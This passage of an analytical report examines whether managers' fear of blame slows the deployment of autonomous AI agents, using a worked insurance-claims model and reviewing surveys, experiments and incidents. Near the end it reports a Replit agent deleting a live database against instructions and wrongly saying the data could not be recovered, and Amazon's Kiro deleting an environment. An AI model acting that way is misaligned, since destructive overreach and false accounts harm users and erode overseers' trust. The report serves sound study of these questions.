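Delay raises the same problem. Suppose the agent would be obsolete in five years and would deliver its $5 million of benefits evenly over that time. Another year of testing would cost society $1 million, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of failure by at least 1.7 percentage points. The manager would lose only $4,000 of bonus by waiting, and so would ask for the extra year for a cut of only 0.9 points.

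The company also cannot easily learn that it is being too cautious, because safe advice produces no evidence about an adviser's ability (*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, 2025). *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) adds that when companies screen risky proposals more strictly, they try fewer of them and take longer to find out which advisers are good. For example, an insurer that never lets an AI agent act alone cannot find out whether its claims manager's caution was justified.

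In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) estimated that one organisation's defensive decisions cost it opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They called this a first estimate, and it covers every kind of decision, so readers can't tell from it how much of the loss would come from AI.

The German survey also has limits, since managers reported on themselves and the link with blame is only a correlation. Of the examples they gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% about giving in to superiors, and few managers thought legal consequences mattered much. Much of this has little to do with fear that a project will fail. Giving in to superiors could just as well lead a claims manager to approve an agent as to refuse it. Artinger and colleagues point out that defensive decisions can be too risky, as when investors before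 the 2008 crisis followed everyone else in buying assets they thought were overvalued.

Defenders of the brake have a better reply, which is that a decision counts as defensive if it is second-best for the organisation, whatever its effect on the public. What is second-best for a public administration is probably close to second-best for the public, but the same may not be true of an insurer. The manager who blocks the 6% agent in the baseline makes a defensive decision that leaves society better off. A count of defensive decisions in companies therefore cannot show whether the public is worse off unless we also know who would have borne the harm.

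### Why a weak expert overrides a good algorithm

People often show algorithm aversion, which *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) defines as preferring human judgement to algorithms even though algorithms generally do better. Most explanations are psychological, but *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that a rational person might do the same to protect their reputation.

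In Weitzner's model, a worker has to predict which of two things is true. At the insurer, a handler might have to judge whether a claim is genuine. The handler has a private opinion, and the agent gives a verdict that both the handler and the boss can see. Each handler is equally likely to be high-skill or low-skill and knows which, but the boss does not. A high-skill handler is right more often than the agent, and a low-skill handler less often. The boss later learns the truth and revises his or her opinion of the handler, who wants only to seem skilled.

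Without the agent, there is no conflict. The only way to look skilled is to be right, so handlers report what they honestly think.

The company would like low-skill handlers to follow the agent and high-skill handlers to trust their own judgment. If everyone did this, only high-skill handlers would ever override the agent, so an override would prove that a handler was skilled even if it turned out to be wrong. In Weitzner's numerical example, high-skill handlers are right 62% of the time, the agent 60% and low-skill handlers 55%. A boss who saw a handler agree with the agent would put the chance that the handler was high-skill at 38% if they were both right and 28% if they were both wrong. After an override, the boss would put it at 100%. Every low-skill handler would therefore start overriding the agent, and the arrangement would not last.

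In the model's equilibrium, low-skill handlers override the agent often enough that an override is no longer strong evidence of skill. High-skill handlers always report their own opinion. Low-skill handlers go along with the agent when they agree with it. When they disagree, they follow it only about 1.5% of the time in the example, although it is right more often than they are.

The handlers' decisions are then right in 585 cases out of 1,000. The agent alone would have got 600 right, and the efficient arrangement 610. Handlers without an agent would also have got 585 right, so the insurer has paid for the agent and gained almost nothing. If the errors are wrongful refusals, policyholders lose money they are owed because handlers are protecting their reputations.

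The worker in Weitzner's model decides whether to follow a forecast, not whether to let a system act alone. But Weitzner notes that, under the model, people would be reluctant to delegate to AI if doing so made them look bad. A claims manager may well feel that removing the handlers' approval means admitting that the department's judgement adds little. If the handlers reject the agent's verdict in hundreds of pilot cases to prove their worth, the manager may also wrongly conclude that the agent is not ready.

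Companies have no easy remedy. They could pay a fixed long-term wage regardless of performance, but this might attract mostly low-skill workers. They could hide the agent's verdict from the boss, but the people who maintain the agent need to see it, and the boss would be tempted to look.

The effect should be small where a company can observe many decisions, because it soon learns who is skilled. It would probably notice if a handler who settles hundreds of claims a month lacked skill, but not if a manager who approves one AI system a year did. The effect also shrinks as the algorithm improves, since low-skill workers then follow it more often. If the algorithm becomes better than even the best workers, the reason for overriding it disappears. Given how fast AI has improved, that may already be true of many routine claims.

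The evidence that reputation causes overrides is mostly indirect. Weitzner cites research in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but the judges may simply have made mistakes. In another study he cites, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) examines such image concerns at work more directly.

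Defenders can also object that the model measures only average accuracy. It treats the agent's errors as independent, so it leaves out events such as a storm in which the agent gets every claim wrong at once. A handler who overrides a good agent for selfish reasons makes decisions slightly worse in an ordinary week, but may still be in the habit of disagreeing with the agent when such an event happens.

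### Where the two sides agree

Both sides think that approvers respond to what a failure would do to their own careers, and that nobody designed this response to protect the public. Both would also expect it to work best against failures that are sudden, easy to trace and not too large. They differ over facts that the model had to assume:

- **How large can a failure get?** The ceiling on the manager's penalty matters most if an agent can cause a catastrophe.
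- **How often does a failure reach the approver's career?** If most failures are slow or hard to trace, career risk restrains very little.
- **What does the public lose by waiting?** If policyholders would gain a lot from quick payment, the manager's caution may cost them more than it saves.
- **What can approvers tell apart?** They may be able to distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, or only a decision they can defend from one they cannot.
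- **Do people with more to lose actually give AI less autonomy?** Both sides have assumed that they do.

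## Do people who answer for the outcome give AI less autonomy?

If career risk restrains deployment, people who expect to answer for an outcome should let AI do less on its own. Early studies, mostly of software developers, suggest that people who feel accountable check AI's work more closely and are less willing to let it do the work at all. It is much less clear whether accountability makes them keep the final sign-off, which is the decision the claims manager faces.

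### Developers at Microsoft

The most direct test is the July 2026 survey in which Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They invited 8,000 developers, and 1,193 responded. They kept 448 after removing incomplete and careless responses, and 412 people whose written answers had no usable content.

The developers rated how accountable they felt for each kind of task, how much they identified with it and how demanding it was. They also described in their own words where they wanted AI over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models then rated each answer on the five-level scale by the highest level the developer would tolerate, and the majority rating counted. Two researchers re-coded a sample and agreed closely with the models. The developers gave 1,535 responses about particular tasks, and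 1,476 were complete enough for the statistical models.

In 74% of the responses, developers chose level 3 or below, where nothing takes effect until a person approves it. In the other 26%, they would let AI decide without needing approval. The table gives the odds ratios for crossing each boundary, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Developer's rating | Letting AI act (level 2 to 3) | Letting AI decide without sign-off (level 3 to 4) |
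|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the task | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Demands of the task | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.42) |
| Own tolerance of risk | 1.40 (1.00 to 1.96) | 1.46 (1.03 to 2.07) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an even chance means odds of 1. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a rating rises by one standard deviation, roughly from average to clearly above average. With a ratio of 0.82, a developer who had an even chance of letting AI act would have a 45% chance after such a rise in accountability. The interval contains the ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The whole interval for letting AI act is below 1, so accountability probably goes with more reluctance there, but the interval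 for letting AI decide includes 1, so those data are compatible with no effect.

The second result matters more for the informal brake, because an approver decides whether sign-off becomes optional. If 26% of developers would give up sign-off on a task, an odds ratio of 0.91 would cut that to about 24%, with an interval from 21% to 28%. This conversion is rough because the model estimates odds for individual developers, not for the group. The results are consistent with anything from a drop of five percentage points, which would be a modest brake, to a rise of two, which would be no brake. The two intervals also overlap too much to show that accountability matters less at the second boundary than at the first.

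Choudhuri and colleagues offer a reason why it might matter less, which they call "deferred answerability". At level 3 developers must answer for the work before it takes effect, and at level 4 only after something has failed. They cite research in which people who expected to explain a decision beforehand thought more self-critically, while people who had to explain it once the result was known mostly defended it. If that is right, the insurer would get more caution from the claims manager by having the risk committee question the approval before launch than by holding an inquiry after the storm.

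But developers were more willing to give up sign-off on demanding tasks, and one who accepted full automation explained that "there is simply too much work to do". In a claims department, work piles up after a big storm, so the temptation to let the agent decide alone would be greatest when a fault in it could hurt the most customers.

The only task rating clearly associated with keeping sign-off was identification, meaning how far developers enjoyed a task and saw it as part of who they were. This is awkward for people who defend career risk as a brake on autonomous AI, because the claims handlers at the insurer take pride in judging claims but don't sign the approval form.

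All the developers surveyed worked for Microsoft, which is keen on AI. They stated preferences rather than configuring a real system, so a cautious answer had no consequences for them. The results are correlations, and people may feel accountable for the same tasks that AI does badly. The survey also measured felt responsibility with a single question, and a developer can feel responsible for a piece of code without expecting to lose a job over it. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers and, as Choudhuri and colleagues report, found them less willing to hand over work for which they felt accountable, but those managers also worked at Microsoft.

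### Anxiety about standing behind AI's work

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with 21 staff at a Danish company that builds software for public health, taxation and other regulated fields. All ten engineers expressed worry about vouching for AI's work, which the paper calls accountability anxiety. Two of the five senior managers and one of the three testers also expressed it, but none of the three architects did.

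Some of this was plainly fear of losing a job. A test engineer refused to connect AI tools directly to other systems, saying, "I won't do that, because I won't get fired." A test manager avoided the more advanced integrations because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for a tester than for an architect. A senior programme manager had heard colleagues say, "I don't know what I'm allowed to do, so I don't do anything." The company had not finished its AI policy, and these colleagues were afraid of breaking a rule that nobody had written down. That fear discourages harmless uses as readily as dangerous ones, and it would probably fade once the policy came out, even if the AI were no safer.

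Anxiety more often led the engineers to check AI's work than to refuse to use it. One read AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and another said the work would go much faster if engineers were not responsible for the code. Three of the ten had nevertheless built workflows in which AI carried out several steps in a row, with points where a person had to check the result. This fits the Microsoft survey fairly well. Anxious people may let AI do a great deal of work as long as they can inspect it.

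The company also pushed staff to use AI more. It rated the maturity of their AI use from 1 to 5, where 5 meant working with agents, and wanted them to move up. The test manager was uncomfortable with the measuring and was sure that fear motivated everybody to use AI. So people's fear for their jobs discouraged some uses of AI and encouraged others, sometimes in the same person.

These interviews cannot show how much accountability reduces the autonomy people give AI. Every engineer interviewed was anxious, so there was no calm group for comparison. The researchers counted engineers as anxious after a single mention of the worry, and they recruited volunteers through the director of the AI programme, who knew who had taken part.

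### When an evaluator can see who followed the AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption*, a 2025 field experiment by David Almog, comes closer to showing cause and effect, though for a different motive. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online labour market Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. After each choice the worker saw an AI recommendation and, if it differed, could switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human resources specialist would score them, and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

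Almog told a third of the workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5% of rounds when their switching was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% in the private condition and 76.4% in the visible one. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

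A worker who cares only about being right should switch whenever he or she is less than 85% sure of the first answer. That cut-off falls if evaluators mark people down for switching. Almog later had some of the workers score each other's records, and they penalised each extra switch about 36% as heavily as a wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on accuracy. A worker who expected this penalty would switch only when less than 49% sure (85 minus 36), and would lose accuracy by keeping the first answer whenever his or her confidence was between 49% and 85%.

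Most of these workers probably feared looking unsure of themselves rather than blame for errors. The specialist saw everyone's accuracy, so a wrong answer was equally visible in both groups. Fear of blame should have pushed workers towards the AI, which was more accurate than any of them. When Almog let them choose a line to emphasise in their public feedback, 11.9% picked confidence in their own judgement. The share was 25.8% when the feedback was also going to mention their use of AI. The low-skill workers in Weitzner's model have a similar fear of looking unskilled.

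A claims manager who fears blame has a reason to prefer an agent with a 2% chance of failure to one with a 12% chance. A manager who fears looking dispensable has a reason to resist both, and might resist the better agent more, because that agent makes the department's judgement look less necessary. In a company where using AI looks modern and confident, the same motive could instead lead the manager to approve an agent.

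Image concerns are also hard to remove. Almog told half of the workers whose switching was visible that the specialist already knew of their good record, but this made no difference. In his companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants earned a bonus for accuracy alone but had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won it. Participants whose reliance on AI was visible still used it less and did worse than the others.

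### Executives and middle managers

There is less evidence about approvers, who decide about systems that affect other people, than about developers and freelancers, who decide about their own tasks. The best-known evidence on approvers is a gap in optimism between executives and the managers below them. In *Accountable Acceleration*, Korst and Puntoni (2025) surveyed about 800 decision-makers at large American companies for the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective. Of those at vice-president level or above, 56% thought their company was adopting generative AI much more quickly than others, compared with 28% of middle managers. The gap was smaller on returns, with 81% of the senior group and 69% of middle managers seeing a positive return on investment.

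Korst, Puntoni and Tambe (2026), in *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It's Costing Companies*, attribute the gap between middle managers and executives to different roles, time horizons and experience of AI's current limitations. Wharton's *GenAI in the Enterprise* adds that middle managers have to redesign the work and keep up morale while executives concentrate on strategic opportunity. Neither explanation includes fear of blame. Such fear could contribute, since middle managers would have to sign for the systems that executives announce, but neither question was about risk or sign-off, and the 69% of middle managers who see a profit does not suggest a group hostile to AI.

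Career risk does appear in the advice that follows. According to Advisory Board's *5 ways executives and managers can align on AI* (2026), Korst and colleagues want executives to show that cautious assessments and failed pilots are valuable data, which suggests that managers don't already feel safe reporting bad news. John League of Advisory Board, a health care research firm, warns that in some companies a manager may find it too risky even to admit disagreeing with a leader about AI. At such a company, a claims manager who has doubts may sign anyway.

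### Information, tools and jobs

Middle managers might be cautious simply because they know more about how AI performs in daily work. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025), which draws on interviews with seven experts on putting AI into use, offers some support for this. It found that hands-on experience of AI's limits made expectations more realistic, but also increased trust. In the Microsoft survey, developers with more AI experience were also more willing to give up sign-off (odds ratio 1.29), though this may be because enthusiasts gain more experience. Still, knowing AI well does not seem to make people wary of it in general, though a manager may well know of serious faults in a particular system.

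Poor tools explain part of the caution. The Danish company dropped its first coding assistant after three months because engineers complained about the quality of its code. Its testers struggled to find good uses for AI, and one engineer whose client allowed only locally hosted models lacked the computing power to run them properly. These problems were reason enough to hold back, even without a fear of blame. AI agents have improved a great deal since the Wharton survey in the summer of 2025. If middle managers were mainly worried about weak tools, much of the gap should have closed by now, and a repeat of the survey would show whether it has.

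The best-tested explanation is that managers are reluctant to adopt AI when it threatens jobs. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and a neutral one listed facts about AI companies. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it by slightly more. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message.

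Managers can become much more cautious about AI without hearing about blame or a system failure. Merritt and colleagues found that lower expectations of AI's benefits accounted for nearly 40% of the fall in intended adoption, and greater perceived risks for about 30%. The unexplained remainder could come from concern for staff, worry about the manager's own position or general uncertainty, but the experiment does not separate these. Managers who watched the displacement video also planned to hire less, which looks more like general caution than an attempt to protect their teams.

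In the study, managers with more authority to make decisions, who presumably have more to answer for, were keener on AI. This correlation is only weak evidence against the idea that career risk slows the deployment of autonomous AI. These managers may also have had more training and support, and wanting more AI in a team does not necessarily mean wanting it to act without approval.

### How to separate fear from doubt

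Almog gave all his workers the same figure for the AI's accuracy, but none of the studies of accountability or of managers' caution controlled for how reliable people thought the AI was. This is a serious gap because *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in controlled simulations that people who were more confident in an AI's accuracy were much more likely to hand decisions to it. The Microsoft survey adjusted for experience, risk tolerance and enthusiasm for technology, but not for this confidence.

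In the worked model so far, the claims manager has known the agent's chance of failure, but a real manager has to estimate it. Two managers could therefore refuse the same agent for different reasons. The first estimates a 6% chance of failure and fears for his career, so he uses the usual failure threshold of 4.2%. The second never thinks about her career and uses the company's threshold of 10%, but she estimates a 12% chance of failure.

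| Situation | Fearful manager | Doubtful manager |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Refuses (6% against a threshold of 4.2%) | Refuses (12% against 10%) |
| Company cuts the chance of dismissal after a failure from 80% to 20% | Approves (6% against 16.7%) | Refuses (12% against 10%) |
| Instead, a pilot convinces both that the chance of failure is 5% | Refuses (5% against 4.2%) | Approves (5% against 10%) |

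A survey would record both managers as cautious, but only the first, the fearful one, is restrained by career risk. The difference also matters to the public because, if the pilot's results are right, the agent costs society $1 million on average. The doubtful manager will stop objecting once she has good evidence, because she was only protecting the company, while the fearful manager will keep blocking the agent.

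To copy this table in an experiment, researchers could give managers who already approve systems the same pilot results and ask each of them to estimate the chance of failure. They would tell a random half that the company would hold the approver personally responsible for a failure, and the other half that it had promised in writing not to. Then they would ask which claims the agent could decide alone. If the two groups' estimates matched but the first group kept more claims under human sign-off, fear of blame would be the likely cause. Researchers could also vary the harm to policyholders while keeping the career penalty the same, to test whether approvers respond to that harm or only to their own career risk.

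*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), in which 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent, gives a hint of what such a study might find. In one task, the agent correctly identified the final version of a document. The students still would not have gone ahead without checking for themselves, because of the consequences of a mistake rather than distrust of the answer. But they had no employer to fear, so they were not thinking of consequences for their careers.

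If personal responsibility reduced the share of managers willing to give up sign-off from 26% to 21%, the low end of the Microsoft estimate, the full experiment would need about 1,100 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is feasible, since Merritt and colleagues recruited 2,000 people in two days. But the experiment would measure only what managers say they would do. To measure what they actually do, an insurer could introduce the written promise in some departments a year before others and compare how many claims each department let its agent decide.

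## Who is blamed when an AI system fails

A promise not to hold approvers responsible can change their behaviour only if they expected to be blamed. The worked model represents this expectation as q, the chance of dismissal after a failure, which starts at 0.8. After a real failure, people might blame the claims manager who signed the form, the handler who was meant to watch the agent, or nobody. The risk of blame restrains deployment only if the manager expects to be blamed, because the handler had no power to refuse.

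Whether career risk deters a manager also depends on how likely the manager thinks blame is. A manager who expects to escape blame will approve the agent, even if the board later fires them.

### How observers judge people who rely on a machine

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way.

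In an experiment at a German university, 149 people each solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide if a stranger got paid. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. Afterwards, participants could raise or cut a decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set separate amounts for success and failure, and for decision-makers who had delegated and those who had not. The table shows the average change in pay.

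| Decision | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Used own work (could have delegated to a person) | +€2.03 | +€0.73 |
| Delegated to a person | +€2.09 | +€0.83 |
| Used own work (could have delegated to the algorithm) | +€2.38 | +€0.85 |
| Delegated to the algorithm | +€2.70 | +€1.30 |

Evaluators rewarded people even after failures, though less than after successes. After a failure, they gave people who had relied on the algorithm €0.44 more than people who had relied on themselves, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Delegating to another person brought no significant advantage. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

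The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. The extra leniency was €0.44 for the algorithm and €0.10 for a person. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

The gap in reward between success and failure, which also matters to the approver, hardly changed. It was €1.40 for people who used the algorithm and €1.53 for people who used their own work. If the claims manager's q fell in the same proportion, from 0.8 to 0.74, the failure threshold would rise only from 4.2% to 4.5%. Participants also did not seem to expect leniency. They delegated to the algorithm somewhat more often than to a person (56% against 46%), but the difference was not significant.

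Other experiments point the opposite way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as turning down loan applicants in a discriminatory way. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. They did this even when they imagined being that human, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

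Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to act differently, and this perception statistically accounted for the shift. They presumably thought of the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled the AI. The studies were not preregistered and the mistakes were imaginary, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

The two sets of results can both be right, because the people in them had different roles. Feier's delegators had no further part in the task after handing it over, while Nyilasy's loan officers worked alongside the AI. At the insurer, a handler who reviews the agent's proposals at level 3 is like the loan officers, and the manager who signs off on level 4 is closer to the delegators. If the results carry over, using an AI increases the handler's share of the blame and slightly reduces the manager's, which is the opposite of what would make the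 brake work. But neither experiment included both an approver and an operator in the same story, so nobody knows how observers would divide blame between them.

### Managers who supervise an AI "employee"

Some companies now give AI agents a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how this affects the people who check the agents' work. They gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Everyone got the same documents, but the instructions attributed them to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex.

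Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did make a difference among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts, who were 23% of the managers originally surveyed. The figures for this group are below.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a second review | 50% | 72% |
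| Responsibility the managers gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. It did not fall when managers in these companies thought a human employee had written the documents, so reviewing a subordinate's work does not by itself explain the problem.

The experiment paid managers for requesting a second review if they had missed more than half of the errors and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most of them, so the request was sensible for a manager who had checked badly. But Wiles doubts that these managers were being careful. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. In a claims department, a second review would protect policyholders only if the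 second reviewer read the file more closely than the first.

A manager at another company described an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group, who worked on the experiment, told Fortune (2026) that an AI "can't be hired or fired". Holding Kevin responsible therefore has no effect on anyone's career.

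If the claims manager's q dropped in line with the responsibility these managers gave themselves, it would go from 0.8 to about 0.66, and the failure threshold would rise to 5.1%. This would loosen the brake modestly, but the evidence for it is thin. The group with AI on the chart probably contained fewer than 200 managers, split among three labels, and they were reviewing documents, not approving a deployment. Companies that put AI on the chart also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, sector or managers' own use of AI reproduced the pattern.

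### Whom workers expect to blame

Surveys suggest that many workplaces have not settled who is accountable when an AI system fails. Asana, which sells work-management software, asked workers who should be accountable when an AI agent fails. According to Startups Magazine, 20% named the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that no one was responsible or that they did not know. If each worker gave one answer, at most 14% named anyone else, such as the manager who approved the agent. In other studies, the answer was the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board (Gaetano, *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, 2026).

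Who is blamed matters most where agents already act alone, which is still unusual. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at American companies. 67% said their company used agents, but only 17% said it let them act autonomously. The survey also gives a reason to expect blame to fall on junior staff. 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees agreed. After a failure, a leader may sincerely believe that the operator knew how to catch it, even though the operator had never learned what to look for.

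### Doctors who follow or override AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, jurors judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice.

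Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about radiologists in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In one version, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. With no AI involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to 73% when the AI had spotted it but the radiologist had disagreed. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist only slightly, and wrongly overruling it made participants more likely to side with the patient. This increase was smaller when participants learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

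A claims handler who expects to be blamed for overruling the AI agent has a reason to approve whatever it proposes, even a doubtful refusal of a claim. In Weitzner's model, low-skill workers overrule the algorithm too often because they want to look skilled. Fear of blame instead discourages overruling, and either motive can make the handler's review less useful to policyholders.

In both medical studies, people judged the doctor's conduct but not that of the hospital manager who bought the system. The results show how severely people judge an operator when asked about the operator's conduct, which is also what investigators and journalists often ask about first.

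### The safety driver in Tempe

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

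The best-known example involving AI happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when Uber's self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

Vasquez could brake or steer at any time, but she had no say over the car's design or how Uber staffed it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found serious faults in both. The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a feature meant to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever its own software was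 driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Her lawyers said that she had been listening to a television programme, not watching it. The board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

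In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms, and Arizona suspended the company's testing. When Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018, about 300 people lost their jobs, most of them test drivers. No public record shows that an executive lost a job over the crash. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018 and sold its self-driving unit two years later.

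Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She had a duty to monitor the car and a working brake pedal, so some of the blame was fair. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the board criticised Uber for doing too little about this. Several of Uber's decisions contributed to the death, but only Vasquez was criminally punished.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, emailed executives and lawyers a warning about the cars' safety, The Information reported later that year. The cars stayed on the road. The executives who could have stopped the tests had less to fear personally than the driver did, at least judging by what happened afterwards.

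### Replit and Amazon

Two more recent failures happened in offices, and neither led to a prosecution or a known dismissal.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the records, even though the agent's replies had ruled this out. He publicly blamed Replit and its agent, while some commentators blamed him for giving an agent access to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

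Much of the news coverage focused on the agent's replies, including a statement that it had panicked. This drew attention to software, which nobody can fire, and away from whoever at Replit had decided that an agent could reach a live database by default. Lemkin was the customer, the operator and the approver, and he had no employer to fire him.

The second case involved Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in December, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Employees told the newspaper about a second disruption involving an AI tool, and one of them called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

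Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error, not AI error". The company said that an engineer had broader access permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected one service in part of mainland China and denied that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon did not name the engineer, and it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

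This explanation places the fault with an operator, or at most with whoever set the permissions. The employees said Amazon treated the AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions, so someone more senior had presumably accepted that arrangement. Amazon's public account does not identify that person.

Companies rarely announce why someone has left, so people may have lost jobs or promotions over these incidents without outsiders knowing. The damage was also small. Lemkin got his data back, and most AWS customers would not have noticed the outage. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of what happens to an approver after a failure that hurts thousands of people. But approvers learn what to expect from the cases they hear about, and these two would not worry a claims manager much.

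### How diffuse blame changes the threshold

The 93% rate of job loss that Karpoff and colleagues found covers only people whom enforcement actions had already identified as responsible, so it supports a high q less than it seems to. When an AI system fails, an investigation may never identify the approver. If companies identified only 43% of approvers and dismissed 93% of those, q would be 0.4.

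Halving q in this way doubles the approver's threshold to 8.3%, just as it did when half of all failures were discovered too late. The table compares this with other ways of assigning blame, for the agents with a 6% and a 12% chance of failure.

| Where the blame falls | q | Approver's threshold | 6% agent | 12% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the approver | 0.8 | 4.2% | Blocks | Blocks |
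| Spread among several people | 0.4 | 8.3% | Approves | Blocks |
| Mostly on a handler | 0.2 | 16.7% | Approves | Approves |
| On no one | 0 | None | Approves | Approves |

When q is 0.4, the manager expects to gain $5,600 from the 6% agent, which costs society $1.6 million on average. The manager now acts as if a failure would cost the company $24 million. That is not much more than the company would actually lose, so career risk adds very little to the company's own caution.

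The manager would also test less. They would spend at most $240,000 of the company's money to remove one percentage point of risk, half as much as before, so they would now skip the $400,000 pilot that was worth running from society's point of view.

A handler who takes the blame can make the manager more reckless than the company itself. Suppose the manager moves the 12% agent to level 4 and, for $100,000, assigns one handler to monitor far more claims than anyone could follow. The handler prevents no failures, so the agent has human oversight only on paper, but the handler's presence reduces the manager's q to 0.2. Paying for the handler reduces the manager's reward by $1,000, and the manager still expects a net gain of $4,600. The company loses $0.5 million on average and society loses $5.3 million.

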